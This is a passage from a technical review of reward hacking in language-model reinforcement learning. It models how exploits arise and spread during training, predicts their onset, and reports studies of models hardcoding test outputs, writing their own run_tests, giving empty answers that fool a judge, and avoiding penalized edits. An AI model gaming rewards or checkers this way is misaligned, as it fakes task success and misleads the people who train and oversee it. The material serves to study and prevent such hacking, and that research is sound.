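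Skalse and colleagues give a similar reason for expecting sudden hacking. Reinforcement learning often settles on suboptimal policies, so better optimization can unexpectedly change the kind of behavior an agent learns. They cite an agent that learned to cartwheel in HalfCheetah, a standard simulated running task, and scored so far above earlier agents that it broke the simulator. They conclude that designers cannot rule out sudden gains in proxy reward.

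Pan and colleagues report that at their thresholds in model size the proxy reward rose rapidly while the true reward fell. That pattern alone suggests discovery, but the smaller agents probably could have blocked the ramp and did not learn to, which would make this a delayed crossing. Keeping a car still on a ramp takes little skill, and even a tiny network can output the same braking command at every step. Researchers could check by training a small network to imitate the blocking policy and measuring its proxy reward. If it scored higher than merging did, the exploit was available and the smaller agents had not learned it.

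In the experiment with finer actions, the proxy reward hardly changed, so any exploit that the finer actions made possible earned little more than the older behavior, unlike the exploit in the example with steps of 0.05.

### The geometry of a turning path

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why the true reward can rise and then fall even when the set of policies stays fixed. (Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.) The paper represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are the discounted frequencies of each action in each state, called the policy's occupancy measure. The total reward is a weighted sum of these coordinates, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space, and the angle between two directions measures how much the reward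 functions differ.

In an environment with finitely many states and actions, the points for all policies fill a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces, usually in many more than three dimensions. Each corner belongs to a policy that never randomizes. Karwowski and colleagues assume that training roughly follows *steepest ascent*, moving at each point in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. From a random policy in the interior, the path runs straight along the proxy's direction. The true reward also rises if its direction is less than 90 degrees from the proxy's. When the path meets a face, it turns and continues along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy. The true reward may fall in this new direction.

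A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows the turn. Let the achievable behaviors fill a four-sided region with corners (0, 0), (8, 0), (8, 2) and (0, 6). The proxy reward of a point (x, y) is y, and its true reward is x + y.

| Point on the path | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start, (4, 1) | 1 | 5 |
| Meets the slanted edge, (4, 4) | 4 | 8 |
| Ends at the corner, (0, 6) | 6 | 6 |

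The path first climbs straight up. At the slanted edge, it can raise y further only by moving left, and each step lowers x by more than it raises y. If the true reward were y + x/4, which is much closer to the proxy, it would keep rising, from 2 to 5 to 6.

Along such a path the true reward changes slope but does not jump, because the path is connected and each leg is straight. But the endpoint can jump when the proxy changes. Suppose the proxy is y + wx. The corner (0, 6) then scores 6 and (8, 2) scores 2 + 8w, so the optimum crosses from one corner to the other at w = 0.5, where they tie. At w = 0.49 training ends at (0, 6), with a true reward of 6, and at w = 0.51 it ends at (8, 2), with a true reward of 10. Karwowski and colleagues show the same effect in an environment with two states and two actions, where the best policy switches abruptly to another corner once the angle between proxy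 and true reward passes a critical value.

They also measured how often the true reward rises and then falls. They generated grid worlds, decision trees and random environments, and tried proxies at various distances from the true reward. The pattern appeared in 19.3 percent of the experiments. More distant proxies tended to produce larger drops, while the number of states made no significant difference.

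### Stopping before the turn

The geometry leads to a rule for stopping training early. Suppose that the designers do not know the true reward but know that its angle to the proxy is at most θ. A move from one policy to another could lower some true reward within that angle exactly when

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy vector).

Along a path of steepest ascent, the gain per unit of distance never increases, so training can stop once the gain drops below this limit. Karwowski and colleagues proved that the policy at that point has the highest guaranteed true reward of any policy on the path.

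In the flat example, the proxy vector has length 1 and the angle to the true reward is 45 degrees, so the limit is about 0.71. The first leg gains 1 per unit of distance and the second about 0.45, so the rule stops training at the edge, where the true reward is 8, instead of at the corner, where it is 6. If the designers wrongly believed the angle was at most 20 degrees, the limit would be 0.34 and training would continue to the corner. If they allowed for 45 degrees but the true reward was y + x/4, they would stop at the edge with a true reward of 5 and miss the 6 at the corner.

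In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop but lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the true reward, depending on the type of environment. It also needs estimates of the occupancy measure, which are noisy and take a lot of computation in large environments, and the experiments used only small, finite ones. New actions that an agent discovers change the polytope and can therefore change the angle between the rewards, so a bound that designers measured for a less capable agent may no longer hold.

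Karwowski and colleagues also outline a way to combine early stopping with refitting. Training pauses whenever the rule can no longer guarantee improvement, then resumes with a better proxy that has a tighter bound on its angle. They prove that this procedure ends at the best policy for the true reward if the bounds hold and shrink toward zero. Ordinary refitting has no such bound. Even with one, the proxy may have to become extremely accurate if two corners have nearly equal true reward, because a tiny error then determines which corner training approaches.

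## How a rare exploit takes over a training run

When a crossing or a discovery changes which policy is best, training can only move toward the new one gradually, because each update shifts the network's probabilities slightly. Yet a plot of the hack rate during a run often looks like a step, near zero for a long time and then near 100 percent. A feedback loop between sampling and reward can produce this shape without any sudden gain in ability.

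### From a chance success to a habit

If a model uses an exploit in 0.1 percent of its rollouts and each training step draws 128 rollouts, only about one step in eight contains the exploit. In the other steps, training has no exploit to reinforce. When the exploit does appear, reinforcement tends to make the next appearance come sooner. This feedback loop stops once almost every rollout contains the exploit.

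Leaving chance aside, suppose that every step multiplies the odds of the exploit, p/(1 − p), by 1.25, where p is the hack rate. The rate starts at 0.1 percent and reaches 0.9 percent after 10 steps, 8 percent after 20, 45 percent after 30, 88 percent after 40 and 99 percent after 50. The first 20 steps raise it by 8 percentage points and the next 20 by 80, although every step changes the odds by the same factor.

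The exploit's final frequency can be below 100 percent if training also penalizes drift from a reference model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves, under mild assumptions, that the success rate under GRPO converges to a fixed point above the reference model's success rate. "Success" means earning the reward, so the result applies to rewarded exploits as well as correct answers.

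### Three growth laws

The speed of the loop depends on the training method. Suppose a policy uses the exploit with probability p and earns 1, and otherwise earns 0. Suppose also that training directly adjusts the log-odds of the exploit, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), much as a network adjusts the scores behind its output probabilities. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that with rewards of 0 or 1, several common training methods all climb some increasing function h(p) of the success rate. They differ only in the function. By the chain rule, each step then raises the log-odds by

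η × h′(p) × p(1 − p),

where η is the step size and h′ is the slope of h.

| Method | Function h(p) | Growth of the log-odds per step | Steps to 50% from a small starting rate p₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | p | η p(1 − p) | about 1/(η p₀) |
| Group-normalized (GRPO) | 2 arcsin √p | η √(p(1 − p)) | about 2/(η √p₀) |
| Multiplicative | ln(p/(1 − p)) | η | about ln(1/p₀)/η |

Under plain policy gradient, a rare exploit grows slowly because it seldom appears in the sample. GRPO partly offsets this by dividing by the standard deviation, which for this policy is √(p(1 − p)). *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes the division as an adaptive step size. Dividing by the variance p(1 − p) instead offsets the slowness fully, so each step multiplies the odds by the same factor, as in the example above. Training only on successful rollouts has nearly the same effect while the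 exploit is rare. With large samples, it is gradient ascent on ln p, so the log-odds grow by η(1 − p) per step.

Adding up the time spent at each value of z, from the start to z = 0, gives the exact number of steps to 50 percent. With r = (1 − p₀)/p₀, the odds against the exploit at the start, the results are:

- Multiplicative: ln(r)/η
- Group-normalized: 2(√r − 1/√r)/η
- Plain: (r − 1/r + 2 ln r)/η

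An exploit that is ten times rarer therefore takes a fixed number of extra steps to take over the training run under the multiplicative law, about three times as many steps in total under the group-normalized law, and close to ten times as many under the plain law.

### Why the slowest start gives the sharpest jump

Suppose that an exploit starts at 1 percent and that the step size in each case puts the 50 percent mark at step 100. The hack rate then develops as follows:

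| Step | Multiplicative | Group-normalized | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 25 | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| 50 | 9% | 4% | 2% |
| 75 | 24% | 11% | 5% |
| 90 | 39% | 28% | 12% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 110 | 61% | 72% | 88% |
| 125 | 76% | 89% | 95% |

The hack rate takes 96 steps to rise from 10 to 90 percent under the multiplicative law, 54 under the group-normalized law and 25 under the plain policy gradient law. Under the plain law, the rate stays at a few percent or less for most of the run, so someone watching it would see almost nothing until shortly before the takeover.

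The contrast is stronger when the exploit starts out rarer. If it starts at 0.1 percent and the step sizes stay the same, the 50 percent mark moves to about step 150 under the multiplicative law, 321 under the group-normalized law and 936 under the plain law. The rise from 10 to 90 percent still takes 96, 54 and 25 steps respectively, because it doesn't depend on the starting rate. On a graph of the whole run, the 25-step rise under the plain law looks like a vertical line after more than 900 steps of waiting.

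### A planted word in a small model

In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Jessica Li measured how the time before an exploit takes over depends on how often the model uses it at the start. Prime Intellect is a company that offers tools for training models. Li trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, to write a story about an ancient forest. In each run, stories earned a higher reward if they contained one particular word, which the prompt never mentioned. The word stood in for an exploit, and its use was unusually easy to check because a word is either in the text or not. Each run lasted 100 steps with 128 rollouts per step.

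The word "whisper" already appeared in 84 percent of the stories before training, so the test of the growth laws uses the other five words. The table below uses the result for "forgotten" to set each law's step size, then gives the law's predictions for the other four words.

| Word | Starting rate | Observed steps to 50% | Multiplicative | Group-normalized | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 (fitted) | 11 (fitted) | 11 (fitted) |
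| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 27 | 47 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 | 51 | 147 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 26 | 63 | 220 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 29 | 87 | 421 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7 percent at step 100 and was still climbing, so it would probably have passed the mark soon afterwards.

The multiplicative law predicts the number of steps exactly for "midnight" but far too few for the other three words. It predicts that "Tuesday" needs 11 more steps than "midnight", when it needed more than 80 more. The group-normalized law is wrong for every word, but by no more than about half. It predicts too many steps for "midnight", "ocean" and "copper" and too few for "Tuesday". The plain law predicts two and a half to five times as many steps as the four words needed.

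Prime Intellect describes the relation above a starting rate of 1 percent as log-linear, with each doubling of the rate reducing the time by 3 to 5 steps. This matches the multiplicative law, which gives 3.1 steps per doubling with the fitted step size. But only "forgotten" and "midnight" lie between 1 and 50 percent, and a straight line fits any two points. Prime Intellect says the relation flattens below 1 percent. "Ocean" and "copper" take almost the same time, but the next halving, from "copper" to "Tuesday", adds at least 55 steps.

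Sampling error in the starting rates may explain some of this unevenness. The rates are all multiples of 1/640, up to rounding, which suggests that they come from 640 sampled stories. If so, "ocean" appeared three times, "copper" twice and "Tuesday" once. With counts this small, the true rates could easily be twice or half the measured ones, and "copper" may have been more common than "ocean".

Errors of that size could make the group-normalized law consistent with the rare words. It would fit "ocean" and "copper" if both had true rates near 0.6 percent, and "Tuesday" if its rate were near 0.12 percent. The same errors could not make the multiplicative law fit. Under that law, "ocean" would have to start at about 1 story in 19,000 to take 44 steps, and three sightings in 640 stories would then be almost impossible. "Midnight" is harder to reconcile with the group-normalized law, because the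 word would need about 22 sightings instead of 10. However, the post gives only one time per word, and Deng and colleagues found that the onset of hacking varies substantially between repeated runs with identical settings.

### Why the fit may be a coincidence

The moderate success of the group-normalized law is less impressive than it looks, because the law assumes that each group is large enough to show the true average and standard deviation. When an exploit is rare, most groups contain no example of it. Davis and Recht's formula for groups of finite size G implies that normalization can speed up the growth of a very rare behavior by a factor of at most √(G − 1). A sample configuration from Prime Intellect, with the same number of steps and rollouts as Li's runs, uses groups of eight. That limits the factor to about 2.6, whereas the idealized law assumes 25 at a starting rate of 0.16 percent.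 With groups of eight, GRPO behaves much like plain policy gradient for rare words, and the prediction for each of the three rarest rises above 100 steps.

Li may not have divided by the standard deviation. In Prime Intellect's *Bring Your Own Algorithms*, the default advantage is the reward minus the group's average, with no division. If Li kept the default, the plain law should apply, but it fits worst, so something else must have sped up the rare words.

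The optimizer is one possible explanation. Adam, a widely used optimizer, rescales each update according to the recent size of the gradients. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this makes updates insensitive to the gradient's scale. A weak gradient from a rare word can then change the network almost as much as a strong one, which pushes growth toward the multiplicative law. Li's post does not name the optimizer.

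Another candidate is the way the trainer handles uninformative rollouts. Prime Intellect's documentation describes a trainer that drops rollouts with zero advantage and averages over the rest. In a batch of 128 stories split into groups of eight, if only one story contains the word, training drops every other group, and the average push on the log-odds is 1/8 × 7/8, or about 0.11 (times the step size). If half of the stories in every group contain the word, the push is 1/2 × 1/2, or 0.25. The word is then 64 times as common, but the push is only slightly more than twice as large.

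This nearly constant push occurs only when at least one story in the batch contains the word. Prime Intellect's *Advanced Configurations* defines the batch size as the number of rollouts, so each of Li's steps drew 128 stories. At the words' starting rates, 87 percent of such batches contain "midnight", 45 percent contain "ocean", and less than 20 percent contain "Tuesday". Growth would then look multiplicative for words with starting rates above about 1 percent and be slower for rarer words, roughly as Li observed. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the default settings may have been different at the time of the runs.

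Prime Intellect attributes the long delay for rare words to an early "search" phase. Waiting for the first appearance can explain only a small part of the delay, since even "Tuesday" should appear within about five or six steps on average. More of it probably comes from the gaps between early appearances, because each appearance raises the word's rate only a little. These early updates are also noisy. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out that when successes are rare, a GRPO update often depends on a single successful rollout, so that rollout's peculiarities aren't averaged out. If the one story that mentions "Tuesday" is also short or mentions a river, training reinforces those features too.

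In the finished models, training for "Tuesday" had also changed the frequency of nine other tracked words by more than 5 percentage points, including "iron" (up 20), "seven" (up 12) and "river" (up 10). Training for "copper" had almost no such side effects. A copper key fits easily into a story about a forest, but a day of the week apparently required a different kind of story. The need for these other changes, which p does not measure, may have further slowed training for "Tuesday".

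### More than two outcomes

A real policy can also solve the task honestly or fail at it, and these outcomes compete with the exploit. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions, in which the policy starts with 94 percent of its probability on the worst action. If the best action has 5 percent and the middling one has 1 percent, plain policy gradient comes close to the best policy within 100 steps. If those two starting probabilities are swapped, the policy first moves toward the middling action and needs more than 7,000 steps to leave it. Likewise, an exploit with the highest proxy reward can remain less likely than a mediocre honest strategy for a long time if that strategy was more common at the start.

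*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) traces such delays to how the method updates a policy that strongly prefers a poor action. The updates can reinforce that preference and at first make the best action less likely. The paper's alternative gives extra weight to actions that are both surprising and successful. In simple choice problems with a fixed set of actions, the time to escape the poor action then grows only with the logarithm of the initial ratio between the probabilities. Such an optimizer would find rare good solutions much sooner, and presumably rare exploits too.

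Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, extend the growth equation to a policy that can answer correctly, fool an automatic checker, or fail. Let a be the share of answers that the checker accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are hacks. Under exact plain policy gradient, the log-odds of a hack against a correct answer change at the rate

a(1 − a) × (L + qD).

D measures how differently hacks and correct answers depend on the network's parameters, and is never negative. L, termed "leakage" in the paper, is positive when the parameter changes that favor correct answers over failures also favor hacks over correct answers, and negative when those changes favor correct answers over hacks.

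The term qD represents the feedback loop, since the hacked share grows faster as it gets larger. If L is negative, the equation can also produce a tipping point. With the invented values L = −0.3 and D = 1, the hacked share shrinks when it is below 30 percent and grows when it is above. Two runs that start at 29 and 31 percent would move in opposite directions, at least until L and D change, as they do during training. The factor a(1 − a) stalls the shift once the checker accepts nearly everything. Training therefore puts little pressure on a model to start hacking if it already solves almost every problem honestly, but a model that often fails can still gain reward by hacking.

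Training also covers many prompts at once, with a different hack rate on each. Deng and colleagues built a simulator in which rewarding a hack on one programming problem can raise the hack rate on others. In one of their environments, the prompt showed a few example tests, and a program could earn full reward by passing only those. Many of the programs that did so were failed attempts at a general solution, and far fewer hardcoded the expected outputs. Hardcoding nevertheless came to dominate training. An exploit's initial frequency therefore does not determine which exploit wins, and they found that it does not determine when hacking takes over either.

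### Reward variance peaks at the takeover

In another set of runs, Prime Intellect planted the word "silver" in writing tasks with explicit rules, such as using exactly five sentences and no commas. The training reward combined a visible score for following the rules with a hidden reward for using the word. In the standard version, the share of outputs containing the word reached half at step 58.

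The runs that hacked went through three phases. At first the word almost never appeared, and the hidden reward barely varied within groups. Then the share of outputs containing the word rose from near zero to about half over roughly 20 steps, and the variance climbed steeply. Finally the word took over and the variance fell back to zero. In every hacking run, the variance peaked within two steps of the takeover, when the word was in 34 to 58 percent of outputs.

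Most of this pattern follows from how variance is calculated. A reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. The variance is still 0.22 at p = 0.34, so a little sampling noise is enough to move the apparent peak around within the observed range. The peak also doesn't help to choose between the three growth laws, because under all of them the hack rate rises fastest when it is at one half.

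The peak in variance is a poor alarm because about half of the outputs already contain the exploit by then. The rise before the peak is more useful, since the variance is at 19 percent of its maximum when the hack rate is only 5 percent. Detecting that rise requires measuring the variance of the hidden reward. This was possible in Li's runs, where the hidden reward was a separate number, but developers who do not know about an exploit see only the total reward.

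### Slow and partial takeovers

Some runs never reach the steep part of the curve. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI laboratory, tried many variations of reinforcement learning on coding tasks in *Investigating reward hacking* and found that models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. This is consistent with the growth laws. If an exploit occurs in 1 of 100,000 rollouts and each step draws 128 rollouts, it first appears after about 780 steps on average. By contrast, a model with 4 billion parameters in *Steering RL Training* learned to hack regularly within a 200-step run, but only after finding the loophole during training.

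A takeover can also be slow because the exploit earns only a little extra reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent. The company traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but two thirds of the mentions of "goblin".

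As in Li's experiment, the loop began when the habit appeared by chance and was rewarded, which made it appear more often, but no sudden jump alerted the company. OpenAI writes that the habit "crept in subtly" over several generations of models. It also spread beyond the setting that rewarded it, as mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt. Some of the models' own outputs, including ones that mentioned goblins, became training examples for later models.

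Cursor, which makes a code editor, saw a faster change in a coding model it trains on interactions with its users. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made. According to Cursor's *Real time RL for Composer*, the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Some questions are useful, but the reward never penalized asking too many. Without intervention, the rate of edits would have fallen "precipitously", but the company noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

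The size of the exploit's advantage also matters for refitting. Under plain policy gradient, if the exploit earns only a fraction of its former bonus, its log-odds grow at that fraction of their former speed. In the earlier table, one run starts at 1 percent and reaches 95 percent at step 125. If a revised proxy cuts the bonus by a fifth, that run reaches only 50 percent by the same step, and if it cuts the bonus by two fifths, the run reaches 5 percent. The result of a run of fixed length changes continuously with the proxy, whereas a perfect optimizer's choice jumps at a crossing, but a moderate revision can still change the model from hacking almost always to hacking almost never. GRPO weakens this effect because it divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the size of the bonus when nothing else in the reward varies. A longer run makes the outcome more sensitive to the proxy, because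 a small difference in speed adds up over more steps.

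## What sets the time of onset, and whether it can be predicted

When hacking takes over depends on how frequent an exploit is and how much reward it gives, but the reward a model can earn by honest work also has a large effect. Researchers have started to use this and other factors to forecast hacking.

### Competition from honest work

The sequence of failed hacking, honest attempts and successful hacking appeared in both of Wu and Tang's small language models across five random seeds. To test the effect of honest reward, the researchers limited how many correct programs, out of the 256 drawn at each training step, could influence the update. In these further runs they set the limit at 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10 and left the exploit as easy as before. The lower the limit, the sooner both models began hacking successfully, including Phi-4-mini, which without a limit kept solving the easier problems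 honestly.

Reward earned honestly can also affect how far hacking spreads. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that easier coding problems slowed hacking and made it less common at the end of training. Extending training from the usual 400 steps to 800 barely changed the hack rates, which suggests that hacking had finished spreading by step 400.

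Tasks can also be too easy. In her runs with the planted word "silver", Jessica Li of Prime Intellect varied how she calculated the visible score for following the rules, but kept the prompts and the hidden reward for the word the same.

| Visible score | What happened to it | Steps until half the outputs contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Requires every rule | Stayed near 0 | 38 |
| Counts only the easiest rule | Full marks from the start | 47 |
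| Requires any one rule | Full marks from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The word "silver" became dominant sooner when the visible score could not improve, either because the model almost never earned it or already had full marks. Li found that banning the letter "v" encouraged the hack, even though "silver" contains it. The ban made the visible score harder to raise, and this outweighed the points the model lost for using the word.

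The order of the table is only partly reliable, since Li gives one time per setting. In a separate comparison, the takeover came at step 64 in a run with no system message. If that run's other settings matched those of the 58-step run, chance alone can shift the takeover by about six steps, which is close to the gap between 51 and 58. The prompt had a larger effect, since a system message telling the model not to write about metals moved the takeover from step 64 to step 41, perhaps because mentioning metals made "silver" more likely.

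Li's explanation is that the two rewards compete for a limited training signal. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, is one way this could happen. Suppose one rollout in a group of 16 contains an exploit worth 0.5 points. If nothing else in the reward varies, that rollout has an advantage of 3.9. If the honest part of the reward varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, the exploit's average contribution to the advantage falls to 2.0, because the total reward has a larger standard deviation. If Li used Adam without this division, Adam's rescaling would have had a similar effect.

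Honest reward does not always suppress an exploit. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the scores of a language-model judge and added a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. Hacking emerged in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. They marked the onset at the point where the bonus had raised the reward clearly above the judge's unbiased score and the feature had become common among high-scoring outputs.

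The researchers compared these onsets with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, which is the odds that a successful output had the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. On medical questions, runs with ratios of 1.02, 0.91 and 0.57 had onsets at steps 68, 91 and 460, respectively. On instruction-following tasks, runs with ratios of 1.09, 0.86 and 0.53 had onsets at steps 116, 301 and 478. Within each dataset, a higher ratio always came with an earlier onset. If good answers tend to have the feature, training on them also reinforces it. However, each run used a different feature, and the features also differed in how readily the model produced them.

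### Which exploit comes first

A flawed evaluator usually has several weaknesses. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted which weakness a model would exploit first. The model answered mathematics problems, and another language model judged each answer against a reference solution. Such judges sometimes accept answers with no content, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:".

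An exploit can spread only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. The researchers therefore defined an exploit's *exposure* as

exposure = N × p × f,

where N is the number of responses per training step, p is the share of the starting model's responses that use the exploit, and f is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. Exposure is the number of rewarded exploits to expect in one step at the start. With 256 responses per step, an exploit that makes up 2 percent of responses and fools the judge half the time has an exposure of 2.56.

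On its own, the model gave one of the 14 tracked types of empty answer in only 19 of 174,760 responses. The researchers therefore planted these types in a short round of fine-tuning, each at 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples, and rotated the amounts so that every type appeared at each level. They then trained the model with GRPO in 36 runs of 300 steps, with seven judges. They counted an exploit as started when its share of test outputs had risen by 5 percentage points at two evaluations in a row, a much lower threshold than the 50 percent used in Li's runs.

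Twelve runs reached that bar, and in all twelve the exploit with the highest exposure came first. The exploit that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of them, and the one that the model produced most often came first in only two. In five runs, the first exploit was neither the most often accepted nor the most often produced, but it had the highest product of the two rates.

Exposure also predicted the time of onset. Halving it roughly doubled the number of steps before onset, as the growth law for plain policy gradient suggests for a rare exploit. Lyu and colleagues tested this on six further runs in which they planted only two exploits, which together made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples. Before training, they recorded their forecasts. They predicted the first exploit correctly every time, and every onset fell within the predicted window. But all six onsets came early,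 at 62 to 73 percent of the predicted step, which is the more dangerous direction of error for a safety forecast.

Without the planted examples, no exploit could have had an exposure above 0.03, even if the judge had accepted every exploit. In the main runs, every exploit that took off had an exposure of at least 1.92. Exploits had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before they took off. If the same numbers applied at the natural rate, hacking would have needed at least several thousand steps. The three runs without planted exploits showed no hacking in 300 steps.

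All the hacking occurred on hard problems. In 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems, seven had hacking on the hard set alone and none had it on the easy set. Part of the reason is that a rewarded answer stands out more when most of its group fails. A second part appears when the calculation also includes the rejected exploits. If the judge accepts a share q of all the model's responses, an exploit's average advantage is about

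(f − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

Take an exploit that the judge accepts 61 percent of the time. On the hard problems, vulnerable judges accepted about 20 percent of responses early in training, which gives an average advantage of about +1.0. On the easy ones they accepted about 64 percent, which gives about −0.06. Training on hard problems thus makes the exploit more common, while training on easy ones makes it slightly rarer, because an ordinary attempt is then a better bet. (The hard and easy problems also came from different sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.)

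This seems to conflict with Li's finding that very easy tasks speed up hacking, but the exploits were rewarded differently. Li's hidden word earned points on top of the visible score, so a model with a perfect visible score could still gain by using it. A judge either approves an answer or doesn't, so a model that already gets approval gains nothing from an exploit. The same is true when a model rewrites its tests, which may be why easier problems protected Phi-4-mini from hacking.

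Exposure is a poor predictor of what happens after the first exploit. In three of four runs where the first exploit was common but less reliable, the other planted exploit had replaced it by step 300, despite an initial exposure of only 0.89 to 1.46. The formula for the average advantage explains why. Once one exploit fills most of the responses, q approaches that exploit's acceptance rate, so another behavior can gain only if the judge accepts it more often and the model still produces it occasionally.

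The race between exploits also matters for refitting, because a small revision of the judge can change which exploit wins. Suppose that exploit A makes up 4 percent of responses and the judge accepts it half the time, while exploit B makes up 3 percent and the judge accepts it 66 percent of the time. Their exposures are 5.12 and 5.07. If the revision raises B's acceptance rate to 68 percent, its exposure rises to 5.22, above A's. With such a narrow lead, chance would often decide which exploit wins, but the result matters because each exploit would give the designers different data for the next correction. When Lyu and colleagues used a rule to block the first exploit in two runs, another took its place only 10 and 20 steps after the original onset.

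### Exploits that work on many problems

So far we have compared an exploit's acceptance rate with the pass rate for only one kind of problem. But a neural network uses the same parameters for all its problems, so a reward on one problem changes its behavior on others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) worked out in *Wrong the Same Way* how this sharing can speed up or suppress an exploit.

Their starting point is a kind of training that leaves the mix of honest and hacked answers unchanged. Suppose that training maximizes the reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, where the KL divergence is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. The best policy then gives each answer y to a prompt x a probability proportional to

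π_ref(y | x) × e^(r/β),

where π_ref is the reference model's probability and r is the reward. All accepted answers have r = 1, so this rule multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and their ratios to one another stay the same.

For example, suppose the reference model gives a correct answer 40 percent of the time, a wrong answer that the checker accepts 10 percent of the time, and a rejected answer the other 50 percent. If β makes the factor 9, the probabilities become 72, 18 and 10 percent. The hack rate rises from 10 to 18 percent, but hacks still make up a fifth of the rewarded answers. Li and colleagues call this share the *hack fraction* and average it over prompts. At the optimum, the trained model's hack fraction equals the reference model's.

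Actual training takes many small steps rather than jumping to this optimum, often with little or no KL penalty, and each step changes parameters that all prompts share. Suppose the checker accepts a wrong answer, "47", on some multiplication problems and rejects it on others. Training makes "47" more likely on the problems where it is accepted, because it scores above average there, and less likely on the problems where it is rejected and scores below average. Because the parameters are shared, both kinds of update carry over to the other problems.

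The balance depends on the pass rate V, the share of all answers that the checker accepts. An accepted "47" beats the average by 1 − V, and a rejected one falls short by V. If every problem counts equally and the checker accepts "47" on a share u of them, the net push is proportional to

u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V.

A wrong answer therefore gains from sharing if the checker accepts it on a larger fraction of problems than the model currently passes. If the checker accepts "47" on 75 percent of the problems, sharing makes that answer more likely when the pass rate is 50 percent, but less likely once the pass rate reaches 80 percent. An exploit may thus have to take over early or not at all, since honest progress and the success of other exploits both raise the pass rate it must exceed.

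Problems rarely count equally, so the general version replaces u with the *effective acceptance*, a weighted version of it. Each problem's weight is the model's probability of giving the wrong answer there, multiplied by how strongly an update on that problem carries over. If a model answers "47" almost only where the checker accepts it, the effective acceptance is high even if there are few such problems.

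Li and colleagues tested the idea on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, using a transformer with about 100,000 parameters. The model answers with two digits, so there are only 100 possible answers, and the researchers could calculate every probability exactly. On each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong one. The researchers kept the checker's error rate constant and varied only how many problems shared a wrong answer.

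The average hack fraction was 0.128 before training. It fell to 0.025 when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer. When all 64 problems shared the same one, it ended at 0.160, and true accuracy was 84 percent instead of 97 percent. So a checker's error rate alone does not determine how much hacking it causes.

The 0.160 is an average over ten runs with different seeds, which ended between 0.02 and 0.56. Their median was 0.11, below the starting value, so under these settings the evidence for suppression is much stronger than the evidence for amplification. When the learning rate was three times as high, the shared wrong answer gained share in all ten runs, and the hack fraction rose by 0.60 on average. At still higher learning rates, even the unshared wrong answers gained share. Whether an exploit ends above or below its starting share therefore depends on the learning rate, but widely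 shared wrong answers did better than unshared ones at every learning rate where training remained stable.

The number of problems that accepted the same wrong answer mattered because the problems shared a network. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network, that number made almost no difference.

The threshold is only a rough guide to what a given network will do. It covers how learning a wrong answer on one problem affects that same answer on other problems, but other effects of sharing were about as large. For individual problems, its prediction of the direction of sharing's total effect was correct 70 percent of the time. The experiment also used identical strings as the planted wrong answers, whereas coding problems more often share a strategy, such as rewriting the test function. Nobody has measured the effective acceptance of a strategy in a large model.

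### Simulating a run before it happens

Deng and colleagues built SimHack, a simulator that models how hacking spreads between coding problems and predicts when half of the rollouts will contain a hack. They collected 325 training runs, with more than 19 million rollouts, from language models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In most runs, the prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the program but did not show the function. A model could write its own version and earn full reward when that version passed.

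The simulator leaves out the network altogether. For each programming problem, it stores the probabilities that a rollout is correct, a hack or something else. At each simulated step, it draws outcomes at random from these probabilities for the scheduled problems and then updates the probabilities for every problem. In simplified form, the update is

S(t+1) ∝ α(B) × S(t) + β(B),

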